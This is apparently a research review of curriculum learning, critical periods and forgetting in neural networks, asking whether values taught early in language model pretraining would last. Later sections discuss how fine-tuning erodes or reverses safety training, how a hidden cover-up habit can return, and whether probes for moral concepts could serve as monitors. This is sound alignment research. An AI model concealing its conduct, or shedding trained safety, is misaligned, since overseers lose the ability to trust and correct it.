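In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. In the hard sentences, a clause separated a noun from its verb, as in "the boys who the dog chases run". When the network trained on all the sentences from the start, it failed to learn the grammar. It succeeded with either of two methods that Elman called "starting small". In one, he began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps of 25 percentage points. In the other, he used the full mixture throughout but wiped the network's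 memory every three or four words at first, then gradually less often.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut did not find this benefit in 1999. Their networks learned similar grammars from the full mixture, and starting with simple sentences often made them do worse. The disadvantage grew when Rohde and Plaut made the language more like English by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture because of its settings, such as very small starting weights. If so, a better-tuned network wouldn't have needed his curriculum.

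Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues gave curriculum learning its name and a formal definition in 2009. Let P(z) be the probability of drawing example z from the full training data. At time λ, which runs from 0 to 1, each example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner draws examples with probability

Q_λ(z) = W_λ(z)P(z) / Σ W_λ(z′)P(z′)

where the sum runs over all examples z′. This is a curriculum if no weight ever falls, every weight reaches 1 by the end, and the variety of the examples (their entropy) keeps rising. Suppose the data consists of three equally common texts: a definition of a promise, a story about a broken promise, and a conflict between two promises.

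| Time | Weights (definition, story, conflict) | Probability of drawing each | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits |
| Middle | 1, 0.5, 0 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.92 bits |
| End | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.58 bits |

The definition of a promise stays in the mix throughout. A corpus that developers sort once and use in a single pass isn't a curriculum in Bengio's sense, because the model doesn't return to the easy texts after reading them. His kind of curriculum also shows the learner easier texts more often. If the learner draws 300 texts at each of the three times in the table, it sees the definition about 600 times, the story 200 times and the conflict 100 times.

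In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tried thousands of orderings of the training data on image classifiers. With ordinary training, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order did about equally well. Easy-to-hard order helped when they cut training short or gave many images the wrong labels. It isn't obvious which of these cases language model pretraining resembles. Pretraining is very long, but web text is noisy and most of it appears only once in training.

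### Training on as much text as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a contest to train the best language model on about as many words as a child might encounter. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that 13 of the 31 teams in the first round tried a curriculum, which made it the most popular approach. These teams sorted text by criteria such as sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or source. Most found no consistent improvement across the tests. The winner of the two main tracks changed the network's architecture and made hundreds of passes over the text.

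Warstadt and colleagues mention one curriculum that brought significant gains, probably the one used for the model that won the least restricted track. Its developers trained it on one source at a time but put the sources in a new random order on each pass, so its success doesn't support easy-to-hard ordering. They had also recombined passages to create 40 times as many training samples.

*CLIMB* won an award in that round for its negative results. It trained small models on 10 million words and staged the vocabulary, the data and the training objective. The vocabulary began with 10% of the possible tokens, and a marker for "unknown" replaced the rest. One version of the data staging moved from speech addressed to children through dialogue, subtitles and children's books to Wikipedia, and another started with the text the model could already predict most easily. The training objective was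 first to predict whether a hidden word was a noun, a verb or something else, and later to predict the word itself.

None of these curricula consistently beat the team's own model trained on shuffled text. Only one of the 24 scores for models trained on text ordered by predictability was better than that baseline. Ordering by source worked better, with small gains on some tests. Combining all three kinds of curriculum gave a better grammar score than any one alone, but this didn't carry over to the other tests. For the curriculum on training objectives, giving the model both tasks at once generally worked better than giving it the easy one first.

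The team had also tuned its shuffled model carefully, and that model beat the organisers' baselines on grammar. If the team had compared its curricula only with those baselines, some would have looked successful, much as Elman's had.

Curricula were again the most popular approach in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new architectures and training objectives worked best. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the top entry on language tasks in the 10-million-word track adapted which words it hid from the model as training went on, which changed the training task over time but not the order of the text. *Batch-wise Convergent Pre-training* (Yoshida, Shiono and colleagues, 2025) imitated children's language learning more literally by going from single words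 to sentences. Its model scored slightly below the official baselines overall and further below them on grammar, with small gains on tasks such as keeping track of objects in a story.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese to the 2026 contest. A separate Chinese contest had 18 teams in its final stage, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) lists a compact model trained on a curriculum among the top submissions. But the contest ranks whole systems, so a high place doesn't show that the curriculum helped.

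*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most positive result on BabyLM text. They first trained a model on shuffled text and scored each document by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient. A document with a high score is typical, so learning from it also helps the model predict other documents. Ordering the text by this score improved average accuracy by over 10 points for the RoBERTa architecture and over 4 for Llama.

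This is weak evidence for easy-to-hard order, because putting typical documents first was not consistently better or worse than putting them last. On the standard BabyLM text, RoBERTa also gained 11.8 points over the shuffled run from a simple ordering by source and 10.2 from alternating between typical and unusual documents. Since such different orders all helped, the shuffled run may just have been a poor one. Shuffled RoBERTa was 7.5 points behind shuffled Llama on this text, but only about 3 behind on two other versions of the data. Schoenegger and colleagues trained one model per condition, so they couldn't measure how much of this was due to chance.

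Their experiment suggests that a curriculum should return to earlier material. Orderings that covered all the text in every pass did better overall than those that moved on to new text without going back. Two orderings that didn't go back lowered Llama's scores by 3 to 5 points.

### Longer runs and larger models

BabyLM models are tiny and are trained on the same text many times. Elgaar and Amiri came closer to ordinary pretraining by training models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens in a single pass. They sorted the text by the age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs. For the largest model, they had the resources to test only the verb ordering and a shuffled order.

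One study tested whether a curriculum sends a model through different stages of development. The researchers computed 14 statistics about the weights at regular points in training, then fitted a statistical model that assigned each point to one of five hidden states. The smallest models went through the same sequence of states under every ordering of the training data, but the time they spent in some states varied. So the curricula changed what these models read during each state without creating new states. A change in values could easily be too subtle to appear in five states based on general statistics about the weights.

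Elgaar and Amiri also measured gradient noise, which is the variance of the gradient divided by the squared size of its average. When it is high, different batches of text push the weights in conflicting directions. In models of up to 70 million parameters, shuffled text often gave noisier gradients than ordered text, especially late in training. Models of up to 160 million parameters trained on shuffled text also deteriorated towards the end, with changes in the output layer that mostly didn't appear in models trained on ordered text. These differences were small at 410 million and 1 billion parameters. This suggests that staging may help large models little, at least when developers sort by vocabulary.

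When the researchers reversed the verb ordering, the model lost much of its advantage in accuracy, so direction mattered. But its output layer still ended in better condition than the shuffled model's, so sorting in either direction gave part of the benefit. The low-scoring text that came first as "easy" included a lot of computer code and specialised vocabulary, unlike the language young children hear.

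Some effects were larger than the overall averages suggest. The verb ordering improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. The word-frequency ordering reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points.

### How the learning rate changes the lesson

Elgaar and Amiri used the same learning-rate settings for every ordering. This is the obvious way to make a fair comparison, but a falling learning rate gives later text less influence.

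If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first third of training has 5/9 of the total learning rate, the middle third has 3/9, and the last third has 1/9. An easy-to-hard run with easy text in the first third and hard text in the last therefore gives the easy text five times as much weight as the same amount of hard text, and reversing the order reverses the ratio.

Recency has the opposite effect, favouring what the model read last. These two large effects might cancel out, making order seem to have no effect on accuracy. Luo and colleagues found something like this when they sorted text from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling at a constant learning rate, but its advantage shrank when the rate fell in the usual way. They recovered some of that advantage by lowering the rate more gently and by averaging the last few saved copies of the model.

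A standard schedule lowers the learning rate as training proceeds, so the honesty curriculum that Aydin and colleagues propose would present its dilemmas when each example changes the weights least. Researchers testing such a curriculum should run every ordering with both a constant and a falling learning rate.

### Deciding what is hard

A text that people find easy may be hard for a model, which could explain some of the failures. Several recent experiments measure difficulty in other ways, but they continue training finished base models on problems with clear answers, so their results apply more to later training than to pretraining.

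In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 20,000 mathematics problems. They ordered the problems by features such as the number of reasoning steps, or by the model's uncertainty about each problem. No ordering gave the best results throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) when they sorted the training problems by reasoning steps.

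| Test and model | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| GSM8K, Gemma | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| MATH, Llama | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |
| MATH, Mistral | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| MATH, Gemma | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |

Starting with the longest problems worked best for all three models on the school test. On the competition test, two models did best with the shortest problems first, and the third did best with the problems shuffled. Each test had 512 problems, which gives these scores a standard error of about two points, so many of the gaps could be due to chance. Llama's gap of more than ten points on the school test is probably too large to be due to chance.

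*Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty using a series of models ranked from weakest to strongest. A problem belongs to level k if every model below k fails it and every model from k upwards solves it. For example, if models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fail a problem and those with 7, 14 and 32 billion solve it, the problem belongs to the 7-billion level. The paper excludes problems that the smallest model solves and the next one fails, since the smallest may have solved them by chance.

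They then trained the smallest model on these problems in order of rising difficulty, in order of falling difficulty, and at random. Rising order did best and falling order did worst. The method also worked when the series consisted of saved copies of one model from different points in its training. This is some of the best evidence that direction matters. However, the ordered runs spent equal time on each level, while the random run drew from all the problems together. If some levels contained more problems than others, the random run trained on the levels in different proportions from the ordered runs.

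To use this method for values, a developer would need a series of models that get steadily better at moral questions. The questions would also need agreed answers, which simple cases of lying usually have but moral dilemmas mostly don't.

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their experiments, easy-to-hard order did best on Sudoku, with 20.5% correct against 16.4% for random order. Random order did best on programming, with 60.7% against 58.0%. On a set of mathematics problems, the best method was easy-to-hard order with half of each stage replaced by random examples.

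Their explanation depends on whether training on hard problems also helps with easy ones. Let g_easy and g_hard be the gradients for the two kinds. A small training step on hard problems changes the error on easy ones by about −η g_easy·g_hard, where η is the learning rate. A step on the easy problems themselves would change it by −η g_easy·g_easy. The ratio of the two,

(g_easy·g_hard) / (g_easy·g_easy),

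measures how well hard problems substitute for easy ones. At 0.8, a step on hard problems helps with easy ones 80% as much as practising the easy ones directly. Below zero, it makes the model worse at them.

In Sudoku this ratio was high, so the model could move on to hard puzzles without losing its skill at easy ones. The ratio was much lower for programming and mathematics, where the model needed to keep reviewing easy problems. Three tasks are limited evidence for a general theory, but Ding and Ye also used the ratio to decide how much old material to repeat, which beat the best fixed order on all three. A developer with a staged curriculum for honesty could measure the same ratio between dilemmas and simple cases, and would need to repeat the simple cases if it were low.

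### A primary school for language models

*CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) builds a curriculum from children's schooling. The first of its five stages follows an American framework for children up to age five. The other four each cover one year of the Cambridge primary curriculum for ages 5 to 11, so the last stage ends at about age nine. A language model wrote 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and answers to teach more than 1,300 narrow skills, and mapped which skills depend on which others.

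The researchers trained a model with 135 million parameters on the stages in order, and another on the same text with the stages shuffled together. A separate language model graded their answers for correctness from 1 to 5. After the same amount of training, the staged model did better than the shuffled one on later stages, including ones it hadn't reached yet, and worse on the earlier stages it had already been trained on.

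The gain on later stages might come from order, but it could also come from recency. A staged model that has just finished the second stage has recently trained on text similar to the third, while a shuffled model has trained on a mixture of the first two throughout. Kalyan and colleagues didn't train a model in reverse order or finish both runs on the same mixed text, so they can't separate these explanations.

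Catastrophic forgetting of the earlier stages was uneven. The staged model fell furthest behind on physical and motor development in the first stage and on digital literacy in the second. According to the map, few later skills depended on either. This suggests that later lessons help preserve an early skill when they use it. The evidence is weak, because it concerns only two broad skills and the map contains errors. For example, it lists a second-stage science skill as depending on a third-stage English skill.

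If the pattern holds for values, a lesson about honesty would last better if later lessons on medicine or accounting also required honesty than if it were taught only in a separate moral course. The *CurLL* text could help test this because it includes some social lessons, such as what to say to a friend whose tower of blocks has fallen. So far the graders have only checked whether the answers are correct.

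### Equal accuracy, different tendencies

Nearly all these experiments measure skill or prediction error, so models with similar results could still tend to behave very differently. Two models can both score 80% on a reading test even if one responds "I don't know" to questions it can't answer and the other makes up answers.

One BabyLM test shows how large such differences can be. Researchers train a model to sort sentences such as "The big dog barked" from sentences such as "A dog barked", which it could do by looking for either an adjective or the word "the". They then present "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the", to find out which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means that the model consistently relies on grammar, and −1 that it relies on surface features. Warstadt and colleagues report that the top two models in the 100-million-word track had almost the same scores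 on grammar (0.85 and 0.86) and language understanding (0.78 and 0.79), but scored 0.47 and 0.28 on this test. The models differed in architecture and training method, so the gap is not evidence about the effect of curricula, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can generalize differently.

There is slight evidence that order can affect such habits. *CLIMB* trained a model on text ordered by source, adding harder sources quickly at first, and it relied on grammar slightly more than a model trained on shuffled text. Jia and colleagues found that the order of mathematics problems changed how confident a model was in its answers, in a consistent direction for each measure across five tests. Confidence is closer to a value than accuracy is, since an overconfident model is more likely to mislead people. But the two orders ended on different problems, so the change might be due to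 the problems the model saw last.

The lack of consistent accuracy gains neither rules out an effect on values nor provides evidence for one. Researchers could start with the models that Elgaar and Amiri trained, which differ only in the order of their text. They could give each model the same honesty training, then the same harmful training, and count the steps before it starts to lie. This would test whether text order affects how firmly a model holds values it learns later. Testing a curriculum that orders the moral lessons themselves would still require new pretraining runs.

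## Whether what a network learns first lasts

The case for teaching values early assumes that early learning becomes entrenched. Something like this happens with language, since adults who emigrate often struggle to master a new one but rarely forget their first. Children, however, learn a new language easily and can lose their first if they stop hearing it. In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues studied Korean-born adults whom French families had adopted as children, some as old as eight, and found that they no longer recognized Korean.

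Psychologists call the early window a critical period, and they disagree about its cause. Some think the brain is built to become less adaptable with age. Others think learning alone makes it less adaptable, because connections that work well settle and resist change. If learning had this effect on every successful learner, language models would have critical periods too, and early lessons in honesty would last without special measures.

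### A second language learned late

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small models from scratch on English and either German, a close relative, or Finnish, which is unrelated. They used GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden tokens, each with about 130 million parameters. The models normally made six passes through about 600 million tokens per language, taken from subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles.

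The researchers had comparable grammar and comprehension tests only for English, so they ran the languages in both orders. They compared five schedules.

| Schedule | Training text | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | English, then different English text | None | Keeps improving |
| Interleaved | Both languages in alternation | Slightly worse than sequential | About as good as the second |
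| Sequential | First language, then second | Learned well | Almost entirely lost |
| Sequential-interleaved | First language, then both | Better than sequential in RoBERTa, worse in GPT-2 | Kept |
| Sequential with a penalty | Same as sequential, but changing important weights is costly | Much worse | Partly kept |

Without the penalty, the models behaved unlike people in both respects. Starting English late did no harm, and the models forgot their first language once they stopped training on it, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. A longer first phase didn't prevent this. Models that made 48 passes through each language instead of 6 still lost much of their German or Finnish, and they learned English about as well as models trained on both languages from the start.

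Which language a network learned first made little consistent difference to its English grammar. In a smaller experiment with ten human languages and the programming language Java, starting with Java helped more than starting with most of the human languages.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers restarted the learning rate when they switched languages, as developers often do in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). This made the models easier to change, so a pretraining run with one steadily falling rate might preserve more of what the model learned first. The models also hadn't fully mastered English. In the interleaved and sequential runs, GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence of a pair about 75% of the time, compared with 89% for people.

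### Making a critical period on purpose

Constantinescu and colleagues could still produce a critical period by making the models harder to change. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for altering weights that matter to earlier learning. When the second language began, the model minimised

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L₂ is the ordinary prediction error on the second language. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of first-language training. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would alter the model's predictions on first-language text. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa.

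Suppose a model has two weights, with F₁ = 0.5 and F₂ = 0.01, and λ is 20. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 20 × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.1. Moving the second by the same amount adds 20 × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.002. If either move would reduce the error on English by 0.05, only the second would lower the sum of error and penalty. The model therefore learns English mostly by changing weights that its German doesn't depend on.

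With this penalty, the models showed both parts of the human pattern, keeping some of their first language and learning the second much less well. The researchers had chosen λ so that the models ended up about equally good at both languages. A much larger λ preserved the first language but almost entirely stopped the models from learning the second. Extra training didn't help, because performance in the second language stopped improving at a level that depended on λ.

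### Lasting damage from early blur

Image networks can develop a critical period without any added penalty. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories. At first they blurred the pictures by shrinking them from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained the network on sharp pictures for 160 epochs, as many as a network that had never seen blur. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times the normal rate. (The developmental visual diet also starts with blur, but it sharpens the images gradually.)

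The timing of the blur mattered as well as its length. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was improving fast, and little or no harm much later. The learning rate could have caused some of this. It fell by 3% per epoch, to about a sixth of its starting value by epoch 60, so sharp pictures that came late had less influence. But the researchers found a similar pattern, over a longer period, when they kept the rate constant.

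Networks that began with upside-down pictures or swapped category names soon caught up. Even pure noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues think this is because blur trains a network to treat fine detail as absent. In their measurements, the middle layers that would normally process such detail stayed underdeveloped after the pictures became sharp. An upside-down picture has the same kinds of edges and textures as an ordinary one, so the network has to change much less when the pictures are turned upright.

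A norm such as honesty is probably more like a category name than a visual edge, because it depends on many simpler concepts. If so, later training could fairly easily correct a bad early norm or remove a good one.

Whether early learning lasts may also depend on the network's size. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image networks of different sizes to memorize arbitrary labels, then trained them mostly on correct ones. Small networks never caught up with networks of the same size that had correct labels from the start, but the largest nearly did. The early phase still hurt the small networks' performance at the end of training, even though they had forgotten most of the arbitrary labels by then.

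Harwani and Zheng report a similar effect in language models with up to a billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models that started with English. The second half was 75% English for both groups, so English made up 87.5% of all training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others. That difference could explain much of the gap.

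### Traces of a forgotten language

Forgetting can also be less complete than it looks. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) simulated international adoption with speech-recognition models. One model trained on German speech for 8,400 updates and then only on French. After 4,000 updates of French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German sentence had fallen to 25.9%. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers scrambled the audio information, so the audio was barely helping the model predict German. Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

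In the first four of the twelve layers that process sound, the way the "adopted" model organized German speech was still closer to a German-only model's than a French-only model's was. The other eight layers had almost no such trace of German. Models that had switched from English to French also had a trace, so some of it came from experience of a related language rather than German in particular.

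Relearning gave clearer evidence that early learning leaves traces. When Plantinga and colleagues trained the models on German, the adopted models, which had learned it before, reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models and 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. Of the groups of layers the researchers swapped between adopted and French-only models, swapping the earliest reduced this advantage the most. The researchers kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up, so the traces of German didn't survive just because later updates were too small to remove them.

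A network can lose a behaviour but keep part of what it learned, because the behaviour depends on many layers working together. When a model trained on German is then trained on French, the layers that pick out sounds change relatively little because they are useful for both languages, while the layers that combine those sounds into German words are overwritten. To relearn German, the model has to rebuild only the overwritten layers.

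The same could happen with a value. Further training could reverse the effect of the layers that make a language model avoid false statements, but barely change the earlier layers that represent those statements as false.

In three of the four language switches in which the researchers varied the length of the early phase, the trace was strongest when that phase lasted roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates, and it slowly weakened as the phase grew longer. They tested only the sounds of a language, and they expect grammar to leave weaker traces. Values would presumably be more like grammar in this respect.

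### Drift back towards pretraining

For a language model, pretraining is by far the longest early phase. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to what they learned in it. In their theory, a model compresses all the text it has trained on, and a little new training worsens its fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment training, the fit to the alignment data would get worse about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

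In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, training error was lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier copy's answers. The gap was clear in some comparisons (0.159 against 0.202) and negligible in others (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict, which would lower the error even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour.

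In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested how quickly models lose their alignment. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when models were trained on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. Among models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in larger ones. It was also faster with more pretraining, in versions of one small model pretrained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

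The later training in this experiment directly opposed the earlier training, so the result doesn't show that safety fades by itself. The researchers also taught safety only after pretraining. If their theory is right, though, a model would return to values it had been taught throughout pretraining. That would support Aydin and colleagues' call to teach values from the first token, but the reason would be the amount of training on those values rather than how early it started.

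Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that misbehaviour is easy to reverse too. After they had trained models to misbehave, a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour. They also found that models that had learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster than models that had learned it from varied answers, even when the later training was on ordinary instructions.

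Huang and colleagues also found that reversed training can leave traces, much as a forgotten language does. They trained a model towards some behaviour, reversed the training until its score was back near the starting point, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. A simple tendency to return to pretrained behaviour doesn't explain this, since the models started the last round with matched scores. The effect also held for bad behaviour, so a model that seems to have lost a bad behaviour may regain it after very little training.

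Alignment can also last quite well when later training isn't meant to undo it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on average, 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. For example, if a model scored 50 on safety after helpfulness training alone and 90 after safety training alone, it would score about 84 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes much of the loss of alignment to training examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would have said.

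### Making early moral lessons last

Learning something first doesn't seem to be enough to make it last. A longer early phase helps in some cases but not in others. More pretraining strengthened the pull that Ji and colleagues measured, but eight times as many passes didn't stop Constantinescu and colleagues' models from losing their German and Finnish. Continued exposure to the first language did prevent that loss.

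In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested repeated exposure by dividing a fixed amount of text about music between the pretraining and post-training of small language models, then fine-tuning the models on chemistry. Before the chemistry training, models that saw all the music text in post-training did best on music. Afterwards, models that had seen some of it in pretraining remembered more, and the best split put some of the text in each stage. This could be because, as in the paper's simplified mathematical model, early exposure builds features used only for music, which training on chemistry doesn't change. Without early exposure, post-training has to alter features that chemistry also uses, and later training overwrites them.

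How recently a model learned something still affects whether it lasts. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models trained on safety text at the very end of pretraining kept more of their tendency to refuse harmful requests through later training than models trained on the same text just before ordinary web text.

A staged moral curriculum would therefore need to keep simple cases of honesty in every later stage, including the first step of post-training, when a model's opinions seem to become mostly fixed. The cases should also vary in wording and setting, because narrow lessons are easier to reverse. Some dilemmas should probably appear early too. Harwani and Zheng's models learned late material better when a sample of it was used for about 30% of the updates throughout training. Bongard's robots did best when every phase included some time in the adult body.

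A developer could also protect early lessons by making the model harder to change, using elastic weight consolidation or a falling learning rate. But the model might then learn the dilemmas badly. Either method would also protect any mistakes the model had already learned, such as a habit of covering up for colleagues, so the developer should test the early values thoroughly first.

Behavioural tests alone may miss habits that later training has only hidden. Suppose the developer finds the model covering things up and trains it to stop. They could then train both the corrected model and a similar model that never had the habit on the same small set of stories that reward covering up. If the corrected model starts doing it again after 50 training steps and the other takes 500, the early lesson is still there.

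## Moral concepts in models pretrained without a curriculum

To show that a staged curriculum makes values easier to read inside a model, researchers have to compare it with ordinary pretraining. That baseline is strong, because models trained on shuffled text already contain readable moral concepts and learn skills in a fairly regular order that nobody planned. Many of these models still do things that they can correctly classify as wrong.

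### Five moral foundations in seven base models

Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and other psychologists developed, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) looked for these five concerns in seven base models (models without post-training) from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

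The researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and about 200 more on breaches of convention. In one care scenario, a woman mutters that a passenger's clothes look ridiculous. At each layer of a model, they averaged the activations for the care scenarios, subtracted the average for the convention scenarios, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v for care. They then computed v·h for Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, where h is the post's activations. If v captures care in general, posts about care should score higher than the comparison posts.

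They did, as did posts about the other four foundations, in all seven base models. Yu and colleagues therefore describe all 35 pairs of model and foundation as linearly separable. The groups overlap heavily, although "linearly separable" ordinarily suggests a clean line between them.

The main measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. The researchers divided it by the standard deviation within the groups. For example, if care posts score 3 points higher across the whole range and the standard deviation within each group is 10, the separation is 0.3.

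The 35 separations ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The median was highest for authority (0.39) and lowest for loyalty (0.24). At the authority median, a random authority post outscores a random comparison post about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. If the scores follow bell curves and the groups are the same size, the best single cut-off would sort only about 58% of posts correctly. So the concept is present, but this direction alone is not enough for a reliable monitor.

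The perfect count of 35 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers considered only layers where the difference went the expected way and reported the one with the largest separation for each pair. In the smaller Llama base model, the difference went the wrong way at a third of layers, averaged over the five foundations.

Some of the foundations are also hard to tell apart. The separation between loyalty and authority ranged from only 0.06 to 0.27 across all the models. In one post-trained Llama model it was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. A monitor based on these directions might detect that a nurse's decision to report a colleague is a moral matter, but not whether the model represents it as obeying the hospital or betraying a friend.

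Post-training changed these directions without creating them. It strengthened care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model and sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but weakened all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. The researchers measured the change at the layer where the base model did best. This favours the base model, so the increases are better evidence than the decreases.

### When moral concepts appear

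Developers often favour selected text late in pretraining, so copies of a model saved early in the run are better examples of undifferentiated pretraining than the finished base model. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted linear probes to 37 copies of OLMo-2 1B, a small public model, from its first 36,000 training steps. The probes were trained to distinguish between the two sentences in pairs of similar sentences. The table shows when their average accuracy reached 70%, and how well a simple classifier did using only which words each sentence contained.

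| Difference between the sentences | Step | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| A moral word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 1,000 | 86% |
| A positive or negative word ("excellent" or "terrible") | 2,000 | 80% |
| The moral context of the same act | 5,000 | 63% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 6,000 | 59% |

In one pair of the third kind, a girl lies to her parents, in one version to protect her brother and in the other to humiliate him. The model's activations distinguished such cases after about 10 billion tokens, roughly 0.5% of its total training tokens and long before any selected text at the end of pretraining could have helped.

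Across the two columns of numbers, the easier a distinction was to make from words alone, the earlier the probe made it. Moral words came before moral context, much as Aydin and colleagues put definitions before dilemmas, but this order may reflect the difficulty of the tests rather than a natural curriculum. The step for moral context also varied from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the sentences were divided into training and test sets, so it is uncertain whether moral context came before grammar.

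The finding that the model uses context is stronger. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds of contextual pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost no key words with them. On the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the classifier that saw only words.

Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracks how moral concepts relate to each other across the same checkpoints. It adds liberty to the five foundations and measures how closely the six directions align, using the cosine of the angle between them (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones). The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 as the foundations grew more distinct. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.01 in the finished model. What the moral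 directions share might still be emotion rather than morality, since the moral sentences were also more emotional.

The same paper also examined dilemmas that set two moral foundations against each other, such as care against authority when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. This suggests that a model that has learned care and authority separately still has much to learn about conflicts between them. The estimate is rough because each dilemma direction came from about 16 pairs of sentences, and noise would lower the percentage.

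Other checkpoint studies give little evidence about the order in which models learn moral concepts. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of one model, using datasets on subjects such as truthfulness, toxic language, privacy and stereotypes. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints examined from a larger model, so its accuracy doesn't indicate which concepts the model learned first.

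### Phases in the training of a small transformer

Probes find only the concepts that researchers look for. Developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure forms during training, also has methods that can detect a change before researchers know what has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists among its questions whether abilities develop through phase transitions and which stages come before a given mechanism.

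In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. During training they tracked its local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how freely the weights can change without making predictions worse.

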